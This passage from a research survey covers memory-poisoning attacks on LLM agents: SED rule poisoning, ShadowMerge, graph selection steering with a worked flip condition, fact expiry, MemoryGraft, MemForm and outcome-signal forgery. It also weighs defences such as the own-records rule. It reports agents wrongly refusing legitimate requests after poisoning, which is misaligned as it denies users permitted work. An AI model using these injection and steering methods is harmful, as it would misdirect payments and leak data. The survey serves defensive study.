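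Even the mathematics result does not isolate the model's effect, because GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw and GPT-4o did not. The researchers suggest that OpenClaw's safety measures reduced the loss in medicine. If so, OpenClaw could also explain part of the greater loss in mathematics. Running both models in the same framework would be a fairer test.

### A rule learned from a real attack

Even a real episode can produce a bad rule. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that writes security rules after observing an attack. They hid an instruction in material that an agent read while working in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent followed it and added an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote could treat all membership changes as dangerous, not just those requested by untrusted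 content.

Before the attack, the agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards it completed 18, and it refused at least one in each of the ten runs. It still completed all the unrelated tasks and blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original injection, so someone who tested only whether SED stopped attacks would have found nothing wrong.

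One episode was enough to create a general rule, and more episodes did not broaden it. As the agent handled more harmless requests, its success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The attack also works only if the agent follows the initial injection, and three other models that the researchers screened did not. In separate tests without an attacker, SED sometimes judged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, to be harmful, and these errors could also lead to restrictive rules.

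Unlike OEP, this attack depended on a real harmful action. When Noor and Jiang planted ten false reports of harm, such as forged audit logs, SED's judge rejected them all because it checked what the agent had done. Requiring a real action might therefore keep out OEP's hypothetical disasters, although the researchers did not test this. It would also exclude genuine warnings, such as a bank's bulletin about a fraud at another firm.

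### When a rare disaster should change behaviour

Reducing the influence of severe episodes could make agents forget rare disasters that they ought to remember. Hu and colleagues warn that consolidation can smooth away outliers and exceptions, leaving the agent less sensitive to anomalies. For example, a purchasing assistant should not forget its only case of fraud because 2,000 other payments went well.

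The objection justifies keeping the episode, but not every rule drawn from it. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs 40,000 and a phone call costs 5. If one in 1,000 requests to change an account is fraudulent, the average loss per request is 40, so phoning about every change is worthwhile. If only one in 200,000 payments to an unchanged account is fraudulent, the average loss is 0.20, and phoning about each one would cost far more than it could save. Fraud is equally severe in both situations, but whether the account has changed affects its probability and therefore the right rule.

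This suggests storing severity and frequency separately. The assistant could record that one outside email reported a loss of 40,000, and that the firm has made 2,000 payments without such a loss. An attacker could still invent a frequency, but the firm can count its own payments. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Noor and Jiang tested a memory of this kind. *PsychoAgent* recommends letting salience fade when nothing supports it, but its experiment compared ways of selecting memories, not estimates of frequency.

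### Storing conditions and testing rules

A rule is also safer if it includes the condition under which it applies. For example, "Phone the supplier when an email asks to change its account" keeps the condition that made the call worthwhile. Based on its results, *SkillPoison* stresses the need to preserve such conditions, but it does not test a defence that does so. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes keeping each lesson linked to the evidence behind it, which would let a later reader check how far the lesson should extend.

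Noor and Jiang did test two ways of making SED's rules more precise. In one, they gave the model that writes the rule a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, an idea they took from an earlier defence called Membrane. In the other, an automatic gate generated eight legitimate requests and tested whether the new rule would block them. It also checked whether the rule distinguished a user's own request from one in outside content. If the rule was too broad, the model had up to two attempts to narrow it while still detecting the original attack. The shares of legitimate requests that the agents completed were:

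| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 52% | 44% |
| One legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Automatic gate | 88% | 60% |
| No poisoning | 100% | 100% |

The 52% comes from a second batch of runs and measures the same thing as the earlier 18 out of 50. Both defences helped without letting the original injection through, but neither was better on both models. The gate narrowed nine of the ten overly broad rules it found. Even when the rule was correctly worded, the agent still refused some legitimate requests because it applied the rule to requests that resembled the attack.

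Wang and colleagues tried a related defence against OEP, in which the agent searches for more varied cases before it writes a rule. The share of affected tasks fell from 59.1% to 37.4% in mathematics, from 52.0% to 27.4% in medicine, and from 71.9% to 46.5% in tool use. Having several agents debate each lesson reduced the shares further, to 28.9%, 21.4% and 30.7%. They reported no results for either defence without an attack, so it is unknown how many useful lessons the defences would also block.

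## How links in a graph memory change what is recalled

The wording of a disaster story raises its importance score. In a graph memory, selection can also depend on graph centrality, a measure of how prominent a memory is based on its position and links. Someone who can add links may therefore change what an agent recalls without editing the existing memories.

The records in such a graph are the texts the agent can read, such as passages, conversation turns or extracted facts. Edges link records to the entities they mention, and entities to one another. When the purchasing assistant looks up how to pay Halden Paper, the search starts from the entities that match the question, called seeds, and follows edges outward to score records.

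An attacker can add a false relation to such a memory, such as one linking Halden to the account ending in 73, and have the agent read it. The attacker can also add edges that lead from Halden to true but irrelevant records, which then displace the account number that somebody confirmed by phone. In this second attack, which Fei and colleagues call selection steering, everything the agent reads is authentic.

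### A false relation that the agent reads

A false statement in a conversation can affect later answers through the graph only if the software extracts it as a relation, attaches it to the right entity and retrieves it for the right question. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that GraphRAG-style systems, which answer questions from documents organised as a graph, resist simple poisoning better than ordinary document search does.

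In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive all three steps. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory, and sends the agent a single message. The attacker cannot see the graph, so has to guess what a later user will ask, what the correct answer is and which entity the question will activate. The message leads the software to store a relation with the same entity and relation type as the true one, but a different value. For example, if the memory links Halden to an account ending in 20, the attack adds a second link to an account ending in 73. A search for Halden's account can then return both, and the model has to choose between them.

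The researchers tested this on Mem0's graph memory with three assistants, which answered medical questions, recommended products and carried out office tasks with tools. Each memory held 20 unrelated interactions and one true statement about the target entity before the attacker's message arrived. Over 565 later questions, the attacks produced the attacker's answer at these rates:

| Attack | Medical | Shopping | Tools | Average |
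|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The GRAGPoison attack from *GraphRAG under Fire* originally inserted documents into a collection, but here it could only send messages, like the other attacks.

On average, the software extracted ShadowMerge's relation and merged it into the right part of the graph in 95.8% of cases, and retrieved it in 94.8%. GRAGPoison's relation reached the model in only 57.9% of cases. ShadowMerge's relation ranked first in 91.6% of the searches that returned it, and nearly every retrieval led to the attacker's answer. With ShadowMerge, the agents' accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 98.4% to 97.3%.

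In a smaller test, Luo and colleagues had a model paraphrase each of the attacker's messages before storage, but the average success rate stayed at 91.3% because a faithful paraphrase contains the same relation. On ten entities from the tool tasks, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Graphiti, compared with 92% on Mem0, because Graphiti merged the false relation into the right place less reliably.

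The memories tested held at most 40 unrelated interactions and only one true statement that conflicted with the false one. A purchasing assistant with dozens of invoices naming Halden's real account might be harder to mislead. The false relation also always came after the true one, so the model could reasonably have taken it for an update. Mem0's open-source version no longer has the kind of graph store tested.

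LogicPoison, another attack from 2026, changes the connections between entities. According to Fei and colleagues, the attacker swaps entities in injected text so that a graph system follows the wrong chain of reasoning. They note that such attacks, like ShadowMerge, still show the model the attacker's material, so checking who wrote each record can trace it.

### Authentic records selected through an attacker's links

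That check fails against selection steering. In one example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares its memory adds six edges, which lift an unrelated passage from a trusted source to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author, even though every record it reads passes the check.

The attacker in this study can read the shared graph and add records and edges under its own name, but cannot edit anyone else's records. It needs to know which entities the victim's question will activate. For the purchasing assistant, the attacker might be an agent run by the firm's courier, if both agents write to the same graph.

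Many of the experiments use HippoRAG2, a graph memory that ranks records by Personalized PageRank. This method imagines a walker that starts at a seed. At each step the walker either jumps back to a starting point, with probability $\alpha$, or follows an edge from wherever it is, choosing heavier edges more often. A record's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

$$\pi = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)P^{\top}\pi$$

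Here $\pi$ contains the scores, $r$ gives the probability of each starting point, and $P$ gives the probability of moving along each edge. In these experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, and the system kept the five highest-scoring records.

#### When a new edge changes the selection

A new edge diverts walks from the seed's existing edges. The share it diverts depends on the seed's strength, which is the total weight of those existing edges. If Halden has a strength of 3 and the courier's agent adds an edge of weight 1, the new edge carries a quarter of the walks that leave Halden. In general, a new edge of weight $W$ from seed $s$ carries a share $W/(W+\text{str}(s))$ of the walks that leave $s$.

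Suppose the attacker adds one such edge from every seed to the same target record. The walker follows an edge with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step, so the new edges capture this much score for the target:

$$\kappa(W) = (1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W+\text{str}(s)}$$

Let $\pi(w)$ be the target's score before the attack, and $m_k$ the score of the last record that the system selects. The target enters the selection if $\pi(w) + \kappa(W) > m_k$, or equivalently if

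$$\kappa(W) > m_k - \pi(w)$$

The right-hand side is the score gap at the boundary between selected and rejected records. Fei and colleagues call this the flip condition. It is approximate because it omits the score that already selected records lose and the extra score the target gains when walks return to it along the new edges.

They work through a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several passages. The question has five seeds. Four have a strength of 3 and a score of about 0.001 each, while the fifth is a hub with a strength of 20 and a score of 0.012. The gap between the target and the fifth-ranked record is 0.00076. One edge of weight 1 from each seed captures

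$$\kappa(1) = 0.5\left(4 \times \frac{0.001}{4} + \frac{0.012}{21}\right) \approx 0.00079$$

The captured score is 1.03 times the gap, so the condition predicts a change. When the researchers added the edges, the wrong record entered the selection in fifth place, and the record with the answer stayed first.

The hub has three quarters of the seeds' total score but contributes only about a third of the captured score. Its existing edges have a total weight of 20, so only one walk in 21 follows the new edge. An edge from the hub still captures more score than an edge from a small entity, 0.00029 compared with 0.000125. But if the hub's score were below about 0.005, the small entity would be the better place to add an edge. A well-connected entity is therefore useful to an attacker only if its score is high enough to make up for the small share of walks that follow the new edge.

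#### Why heavier edges stop helping

The new edges can divert at most all the walks that leave the seeds, whatever their weight, so the captured score cannot exceed $(1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)$. In the five-seed example this limit is 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.008, about ten times what edges of weight 1 capture. By this approximation, such edges cannot close a gap larger than 0.008 at any weight. Edges of weight 1 capture a quarter of the limit at each small entity but only 1/21 of it at the hub, so adding weight makes the most difference at the hub.

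On four test graphs, six edges of weight 1 or less changed 32% to 50% of the selections that used PageRank. Edges of weight 120 changed 88% to 98%. The rate levelled off gradually as the weight increased, although the researchers describe it as saturated by a weight of about 16. On one graph, it was 67% at weight 4, 83% at weight 16 and 94% at weight 120.

### Predicting which selections will change

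An operator can calculate both sides of the flip condition before any attack. To test such predictions, Fei and colleagues built a new graph from 1,000 HotpotQA questions and recorded their predictions before adding edges. When a selection that changed was compared with one that did not, the one that changed had the higher ratio of predicted gain to gap about 99% of the time. The predictions underestimated how many selections would change by at most 5.3 percentage points, mainly because the approximation leaves out returning walks.

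In these tests, the researchers inserted edges directly into HippoRAG2's graph. An outside attacker could not do this, because HippoRAG2 accepts only text and creates the edges itself. The results therefore measure how sensitive the ranking is to new edges, but they don't measure how easily an attacker could create those edges.

A second test restricted the attacker to text. For each seed, the attacker wrote one short passage relating it to an entity in the record that had just missed selection, and HippoRAG2 extracted edges from these passages. On 200 other questions, this changed 36.5% of selections without any of the attacker's passages appearing among the selected records. Passages about unrelated entities changed none. Ordinary text can therefore change which records are selected, although this attacker needed to know which record had just missed selection. The flip condition was less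 accurate in this test, ranking a changed selection above an unchanged one about 85% of the time.

### Moving an entity to another community

Some graph memories retrieve summaries of whole regions of the graph. Microsoft GraphRAG, for example, divides its entities into communities using the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with more links among their members than chance would produce. A model summarises each community, and the system uses these summaries to answer broad questions.

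If an attacker adds enough links between an entity and another community, the Leiden algorithm will move the entity there. The number of links needed can be predicted from the existing graph. On two graphs extracted by Graphiti, the median was at most two. No entities moved when the attacker added less than a quarter of the links needed, and 99.9% moved when the attacker added between one and two times the number needed.

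Ordinary conversation can create such links. In one test, a speaker, Sam, said that a Prius and a cabin now went together. Graphiti stored a link between the two, and the Prius moved from a community of 60 entities to one of three. When another speaker, Evan, asked about his car, the system gave the model the wrong summary. Across 60 entities in ten conversations, one such remark moved about a quarter of them into the wrong community, and three remarks moved half.

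The effect on answers was much smaller. With six added edges, the model was given the right community for 51.3% of questions, down from 84.5%, but accuracy fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%. After three spoken remarks, accuracy rose to 12.0%. Accuracy was so low to begin with that this test could hardly have detected much harm.

### Making a true fact expire

Links in a graph can also carry a status. When Graphiti processes a statement that contradicts a stored fact, it keeps the fact but marks it as no longer valid, and it doesn't record whose statement caused the change. An attacker who tells the purchasing assistant that Halden has closed the account ending in 20 might hide the true number without the assistant ever reading a false one.

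Fei and colleagues tested this on nine long conversations. A single contradicting remark by the other speaker made the fact needed for the answer expire in 158 of 187 cases, while an unrelated remark never did. The model had originally answered 66 of these questions correctly. When the search returned only facts that were still valid, the model got 64% of those 66 wrong after the contradiction and 5% wrong after an unrelated remark.

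In this test, the software had already removed every fact that the other speaker supported, so the attacker's own words did not mislead the model. The published defence A-MemGuard, which compares retrieved memories for consistency, prevented none of the 42 wrong answers. On the same questions without an attack, it spoiled 9 of the 42 correct answers by discarding the needed fact as an outlier.

### Ten selection methods

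Using links does not by itself make a method vulnerable. Fei and colleagues asked two things about the code of each method. Can added links, or a limit on the number of candidates, change which records it considers? And can the part of the score that comes from links keep growing as someone adds more? They classified a method as exposed if the answer to either was yes, then tested the classification:

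| System and method | Exposed | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2, Personalized PageRank | Yes | Selections changed as the flip condition predicted |
| HippoRAG2, search by meaning when it finds no seeds | No | No selection changed |
| Graphiti, distance from the user | No | None of 430 selections changed |
| Graphiti, merged keyword and meaning rankings | No | None of 135 selections changed |
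| Graphiti, number of mentions | Yes | Resubmitted facts displaced the needed one, as described earlier |
| Mem0, search by meaning | No | No selection changed |
| Mem0, graph search | Yes | 100 or more added links removed the needed record from the candidates in 50% of cases |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, communities | Yes | 94–98% of entities moved once past the threshold, in the part of the graph it clusters by default |
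| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | Yes | One added row brought a wrong passage into 63% of searches |
| LightRAG, local search | No | None of 36 selections changed |

Graphiti's distance ranking depends on links but is not exposed to added ones, because it first finds candidates by their content and then checks how far each one is from the user. For 392 of the 430 questions, every candidate was already one step away, so more links could not bring any of them closer. GraphRAG's local search instead counts how many relations cite each passage, with no upper limit.

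The classification covers only how links can affect the ranking, so a method in the "No" rows can still retrieve a false record. To exploit the exposed methods, an attacker also needs a way to create the links. The test of GraphRAG's local search wrote rows directly into the graph store, which an outsider who can only send emails could not do.

### How often a changed selection causes harm

In the five-seed example, the attack succeeded in changing the selection, but the model could still read the right record. To find out how often a change matters, Fei and colleagues counted wrong answers and actions only in cases that the agent had got right before the attack:

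| Attack | Task | Cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added directly | Money transfers | 22 of 499 (4.4%) |
| Edges added by a compromised agent | Money transfers from a shared memory | 14 of 132 (10.6%) |
| Text only | Questions | 8 of 140 (5.7%) |
| One contradicting remark | Questions, searching only valid facts | 42 of 66 (64%) |

All the transfers took place in a simulated ledger. In the first test, a check on who wrote each record would have allowed all 22 misdirected payments.

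The text-only attack that changed 36.5% of selections unseen therefore made fewer than 6% of correct answers wrong. The contradicting remark did far more damage because it usually removed the one fact the answer needed, whereas new edges often added an irrelevant record and left the right one in place.

Harmful answers were also concentrated where the flip condition predicted a change. On a conversation memory, 8.1% of the 1,372 cases above the condition's threshold led to a harmful answer. None of the 316 cases below it did, although the selection changed in 18% of them. The condition can therefore rule out many questions as targets, but most of the questions it flags would still receive the right answer.

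Misdirected payments can be serious even at a rate of 4.4%. But an operator who treated the share of changed selections as the share of wrong payments would greatly overestimate the danger.

### The own-records rule

A defence that finds suspicious links and discards any selected record near them can remove correct records, because the attacker chooses where the links end. If the courier's agent links Halden to an old toner order, the defence may discard the records around Halden, including the correct account number.

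Fei and colleagues propose a different defence, the own-records rule. When the system searches on behalf of one party, it counts another party's link only if the link connects to one of that other party's own records. Their repair for mention counts is one case of this rule. The courier's link from Halden to the firm's toner order would have no effect on the firm's searches. The courier's link from Halden to its own delivery report would still count, so the assistant could find the report. The firm can treat an agent it trusts as part of itself.

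HippoRAG2 needs two further changes because its walks can also start at records whose text matches the question. The first ends any walk that restarts at another party's record, so the record cannot pass its score to its neighbours. The second prevents the other party's passages from diluting an entity's starting weight by mentioning it many times.

They compared the rule with other defences on a memory of two-person conversations, where more than half of the victim's questions needed something the other speaker had said. The first column below gives the average share of needed records that the system found with no attack. The second gives the share of questions for which it selected a needed record while heavy edges pointed to a wrong one:

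| Defence | Needed records found, no attack | Needed record selected, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Keep the other speaker's records but remove all links from them | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Discard records within two steps of a suspicious link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

In a separate run, the own-records rule reached 58.8% under attack, compared with 59.1% for a defence that knew exactly which links belonged to the attack. In the tests of harm, the rule prevented all the misdirected transfers but left four wrong answers after the text-only attack and one after the contradicting remarks.

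#### What the rule guarantees

Under the rule, an attacker can still influence a search, but only through its own records. Let $A$ be the attacker's records that its new or changed links touch. Let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be the scores before and after the attack, counting only walks that start outside the attacker's records. The scores of all other records then change by a total of at most

$$\lVert \omega' - \omega \rVert_1 \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\omega(A) + \omega'(A)\right)$$

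This is because a walk behaves exactly as it did before the attack until it enters one of the attacker's records. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the multiplier is 4. If the courier's records had a combined score of 0.001 both before and after the attack, the scores of everyone else's records could change by at most 0.008 in total. Without the rule, the courier's agent could change the firm's scores even if it had no records. The guarantee assumes that the attack doesn't change the starting weights outside the attacker's records. This is true of any attack that only adds links.

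The researchers also prove that a filter that judges each link by its writer and endpoints cannot keep more of the attacker's links and still provide this guarantee. The proof applies only to PageRank. They tested the rule on communities and on Graphiti's facts but did not prove a bound for either.

#### Costs

The rule did not reduce recall in the conversation memory in the table. But when another party had written much of what the victim needed, the rule reduced the share of needed records found by up to 3.2 percentage points, because some useful paths used links that the rule ignores.

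Community search loses more under the rule. With no attack, the share of questions for which the model saw the right community fell from 84.5% to 71.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The system must also divide the graph separately for each party and write new summaries, which took about 46 model calls per party in these tests. For PageRank, the extra work added only 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per question.

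As with mention counts, the rule can also exclude honest outsiders. If a bank reported that Halden's old account had closed, the report would expire the old number in the firm's searches only if the firm trusted the bank or the bank had supplied that number.

#### Silencing a seed

An attacker who knows the rule can attach many of its own records to the seeds of a question. These links count because each one touches one of the attacker's records. Walks that leave Halden then mostly go to the courier's records and return to Halden, so few reach the firm's payment notes, an effect Fei and colleagues call silencing.

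In the conversation memory, completely silencing the seeds pushed the needed record out of the selection for 9.7% of questions, but the attacker had to add thousands of records, more than the whole conversation contained. For about three quarters of the affected questions, the selection also included something the attacker had written, which an authorship check could detect. For 2.4% of all questions, the needed record disappeared and nothing the attacker had written was selected. An attacker who chose the best placement separately for each question raised this share to at most 9.5%, using up to 1,024 records.

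No filter can prevent silencing if it keeps full weight on the links between a writer's records and the entities those records mention. A system could limit the weight one writer attaches to a seed, but an attacker with several identities could get around that limit. The guarantee applies to each writer separately, so it also depends on correctly identifying who wrote each record.

The own-records rule would not stop ShadowMerge either, because a false account link for Halden is the attacker's own record, and the rule leaves such records available to the search. Luo and colleagues suggest checking whether a new value conflicts with an existing one, whether its writer has the authority to change it, and whether other users should see the conflict before someone resolves it. They did not test these checks, so it is unknown how many genuine changes of account the checks would also block.

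## How fabricated success feedback spreads bad procedures

Importance, mentions and links mainly affect which records an agent retrieves. A record of past work can also include an outcome signal, which marks whether the work succeeded and affects whether the agent repeats it. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves the routine it used for one invoice: match the invoice to the order, take the account number from the latest email, and pay. This routine pays the account in the latest email even if the supplier didn't send that email. If the routine is saved as a success, the assistant may use it for every supplier.

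### Four kinds of success signal

An outcome signal can be an observed outcome, a user's rating, a model's judgement or a mere claim in a stored record. After a payment to the account ending in 73, all four could be positive even though Halden Paper has received nothing:

| Signal | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | The bank's system reports that the transfer went through | Who owns the account |
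| User's rating | The clerk rates the task a success because the invoice has left the queue | Whatever the clerk did not check |
| Model's judgement | A second model reads the log and finds that every step ran without an error | Whatever happened outside the log |
| Claim in a record | The stored routine has the tag "validated" | Whether anybody ever ran the routine |

The bank's report at least shows that money moved. A rating depends on the user's knowledge and honesty, and in the MINJA experiments the user was the attacker. The tag may not be evidence of anything, because its author can write it without running the routine.

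Memory systems have good reason to favour successes, because a routine that has worked ten times is usually a better choice than an untried one. The model adds to this preference when it treats a past success as an example and copies its steps. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) calls this tendency the semantic imitation heuristic.

The attacker needs to supply only the first success, because copying the bad routine can produce more evidence of the same poor quality. Each time the assistant uses the routine, the bank reports another completed transfer, and the software may store it as another success.

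### How false successes change a running score

Some systems keep a score for each procedure and adjust it after every use. A simple invented rule is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.3\,(r - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the procedure's score, and $r$ is 1 after a reported success and 0 after a reported failure. Each report moves the score 30% of the way towards $r$. If the assistant's bad routine starts at 0.5 and an attacker brings about three false successes, followed by one real failure, the score changes as follows:

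| Report | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| False success | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.65 |
| False success | 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 | 0.755 |
| False success | 0.755 + 0.3 × 0.245 | 0.829 |
| Real failure | 0.829 − 0.3 × 0.829 | 0.58 |

The routine failed the only time anybody checked it, yet its score is higher than when it started. A second real failure would lower its score to 0.41. If a sound routine scored 0.7, two false successes would be enough to put the bad one ahead, and the assistant would then keep choosing the bad one until a failure was detected.

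An attacker gains most by reporting last, because this rule gives recent reports more weight. If the real failure came first, the same four reports would leave the score at 0.78.

### MemoryGraft and records of work that nobody did

Srivastava and He planted fabricated successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, the MetaGPT framework's data analysis agent, running on GPT-4o. Their attacker can supply documents, such as a project's README file, but cannot edit the memory, change the search settings or see other users' requests. The agent keeps its memory between sessions, doesn't record where memories came from, and treats whatever it retrieves as its own past success.

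The attack also relies on the agent running code that it finds in documentation, so it applies to far fewer agents than an attack that works through ordinary text. When the agent runs the code block in the attacker's document, the code builds a memory store and saves it where later sessions will load it. An agent that runs a stranger's code has a serious security problem even if it has no memory.

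The planted store held 100 sound records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records contained advice to take shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, marking failed checks as passed or sending data to an outside service, and each had tags such as "validated" and "safe". Srivastava and He then wrote 12 ordinary requests for tasks such as cleaning data and preparing reports. For each request, the agent retrieved the three records that matched best by keyword and the three that matched best by meaning, then merged the two lists.

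Across the 12 requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The poisoned records covered many of the same topics as the requests, which helps explain their high share.

Srivastava and He measured only retrieval. They state in the abstract that the agent adopts the unsafe patterns, but they don't report how often it skipped a check or sent data away. They also didn't run a version without the "validated" and "safe" tags, so their results can't show whether claims of success helped the records rank highly or made the model more likely to follow them.

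### Forged successes and directly written conclusions

An attacker could write a bad rule directly into an agent's memory, or forge records of past successes and let the agent derive the rule from them. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches in a benchmark of invented workplace decisions.

In one scenario, a customer support agent has to decide when to merge two tickets. Merging is right when the account and order numbers match. The researchers tested direct writing by putting the attacker's rule into memory themselves. They tested forged evidence by giving the agent a history of four records, three of them fabricated. In each fabricated record, someone merged tickets from unrelated orders, which supposedly solved the customer's problem. The agent then wrote its own rule from the history.

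The researchers counted only decisions that the model got right both without memory and with a memory formed from honest records. The attacks changed these shares of decisions to the attacker's choice:

| Model | Multiple choice: direct writing | Multiple choice: forged evidence | Own words: direct writing | Own words: forged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 86.0% | 72.7% |
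| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 89.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 58.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 48.2% | 68.1% |

Writing directly to memory did better than forging evidence in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Averaged over the models, it led by one percentage point when they chose from a list and by about 20 points when they answered in their own words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, forged evidence worked better in both formats. Depending on the model, an attacker who can't write to memory but can influence what an agent learns from may be nearly as effective as one who can.

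The forged records looked like ordinary observations, and the agent had no way to check them. Pan and colleagues note that they did not test whether an agent would use outside verification if it had access to it. The forged records also described different situations and actions from the honest ones, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole fabricated history, not just the word "successfully".

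#### Real successes in a misleading selection or order

Real successes can also mislead an agent. In another *MemForm* test, the attacker forged nothing but influenced which four records the agent kept from a pool of about nine. Depending on the model, this changed between 52.4% and 84.3% of multiple-choice decisions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash formed its memory from the whole pool instead, its share of correct decisions on the same questions rose from 28.8% to 96.2%. Much of that gain may come simply from having more records.

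In another test, the researchers changed only the order of the records. The agent received six records one at a time, three favouring each action, and revised its memory as it went. When the records favouring the attacker's action came last, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the correct decision in 42.1% of cases, compared with 77.5% when the order was random. The running score was also sensitive to order, with the same four reports giving 0.58 or 0.78. However, the size of the effect on the agent depended on how the software updated its memory.

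### Changing the recorded outcome

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, came closer to isolating the effect of the outcome by varying the outcome field of a stored record. In the attack tested, one agent asks another to install a tool that later steals a file. Before the request, the target's memory held a record of an earlier task of the same type that had succeeded, one that had failed, or one of each. All the targets used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

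Han tried four set-ups, with 20 runs for each memory condition. The incoming message had either a strong label warning that it was untrusted or a weak one stating only how it had arrived. In one set-up, the attacker also made the message look as if the user had sent it. The model failed to refuse the request in these shares of runs:

| Set-up | No memory | Past success | Past failure | One of each |
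|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 80% | 0% | 5–10% |
| Claude Code, strong label, forged sender | 85% | 100% | 5% | 70–80% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 95% | 20% | 80–90% |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0–5% |
| All four | 40.0% | 81.2% | 6.2% | 41.2–43.8% |

A single past success undid much of the protection from the strong label. When the agent failed to refuse, its other safeguards sometimes stopped the theft. The attacker obtained the file in 67.5% of runs with a past success and in none with a past failure.

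Comparing the success and failure results with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the 40% result without memory, because the runs without memory came from an earlier experiment. Han found that results for one set-up had shifted considerably from those of a previous study. The experiment also used only one model. Han placed the records in memory directly, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could get them there.

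When memory held both a success and a failure, their order made no detectable difference, unlike in *MemForm*. This may be because Han's agents could read both records side by side, whereas the agents in *MemForm* revised their memory after each record. In three of the set-ups, the two records roughly cancelled out, but with OpenClaw and a weak label, the model still refused less often than it did without memory.

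The strong effect of a past failure suggests that attackers could also exploit false reports of failure. Under the invented rule, three reports that phoning Halden had wasted time and settled nothing would lower that routine's score from 0.5 to 0.17, and the assistant might stop phoning. Han did not test this kind of attack.

### When a false observation scores as high as a true one

Even if the software records outcomes exactly as the agent observes them, a step can succeed technically while returning false information. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) analyses such a case in a system that organises an agent's steps as a tree and scores each one. A successful action gets 0.75 and a failed one gets 0.30.

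In their example, the agent has to find the authors of a well-known research paper. It looks in three places for the author list:

| Source | What the agent finds | Recorded outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official abstract page | The right paper, but not the full author list | Success | 0.75 |
| Unofficial mirror page | A fabricated claim that the paper has one author | Success | 0.75 |
| Official PDF | The full author list | Success | 0.75 |

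The mirror page loads and returns an answer, so the software does not record a failure. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects whether an action worked, not whether its result is true. Earlier in the example, an unofficial blog contains another unsupported claim, but the software records that lookup as a failure and gives it a score of 0.30. The two false claims score differently only because the software recorded the lookups differently.

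#### How the false record can lose its score

The system can lower the mirror page's score later. Each time the model considers a memory for the prompt but doesn't choose it, the software multiplies the memory's score by a number below 1, and this number shrinks with each consecutive miss. If the basic multiplier were 0.9, three consecutive misses would take the mirror page from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.40. But a memory that the model chooses keeps its score, so this correction works only if the model already prefers the official source. The software can also mark the false record as obsolete once the official list replaces it.

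The tree also scores whole branches, to decide which ones to leave out of the prompt:

$$U = 0.6 \times \text{highest score} + 0.3 \times \text{average score} - 0.2 \times F - 0.2 \times O$$

Here $F$ is the share of failed actions and $O$ the share of obsolete records, and the system drops a branch whose $U$ is below 0.10. Counting only the actions, a branch with three failures scores 0.18 + 0.09 − 0.20 = 0.07, so the system drops it. If the system wrongly recorded one of those failures as a success, the branch would score about 0.45 and stay. Because the highest score has the largest weight, one false success can keep the whole branch in memory.

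#### Results with poisoned memories

Dao and colleagues tested the system on 100 long tasks whose memories included 409 poisoned records and 709 sound ones. With a plain chronological memory, the poisoned records compromised 99.5% of the critical reasoning steps. The tree without scores lowered this to 63.1%, and the full system lowered it to 41.9%. The full system completed 57.5% of the tasks, compared with 18.3% for the plain memory.

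Outcome scores therefore helped overall, even though they could not identify the mirror page. The researchers did not report separate results for poisoned records that the software had recorded as successes, where the scores should help least. Their main benchmark tests also started a new tree for each question, so they do not show how the scores work when memories last between sessions.

### BadEvolve and skills learned from poisoned tasks

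Some agents improve by attempting practice tasks, comparing their answers with reference answers, and writing skills based on what worked. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BadEvolve, an attack on this kind of learning. The attacker adds practice tasks with reference answers that lead the agent to write a bad skill, without changing the agent's skills or the records of its work directly.

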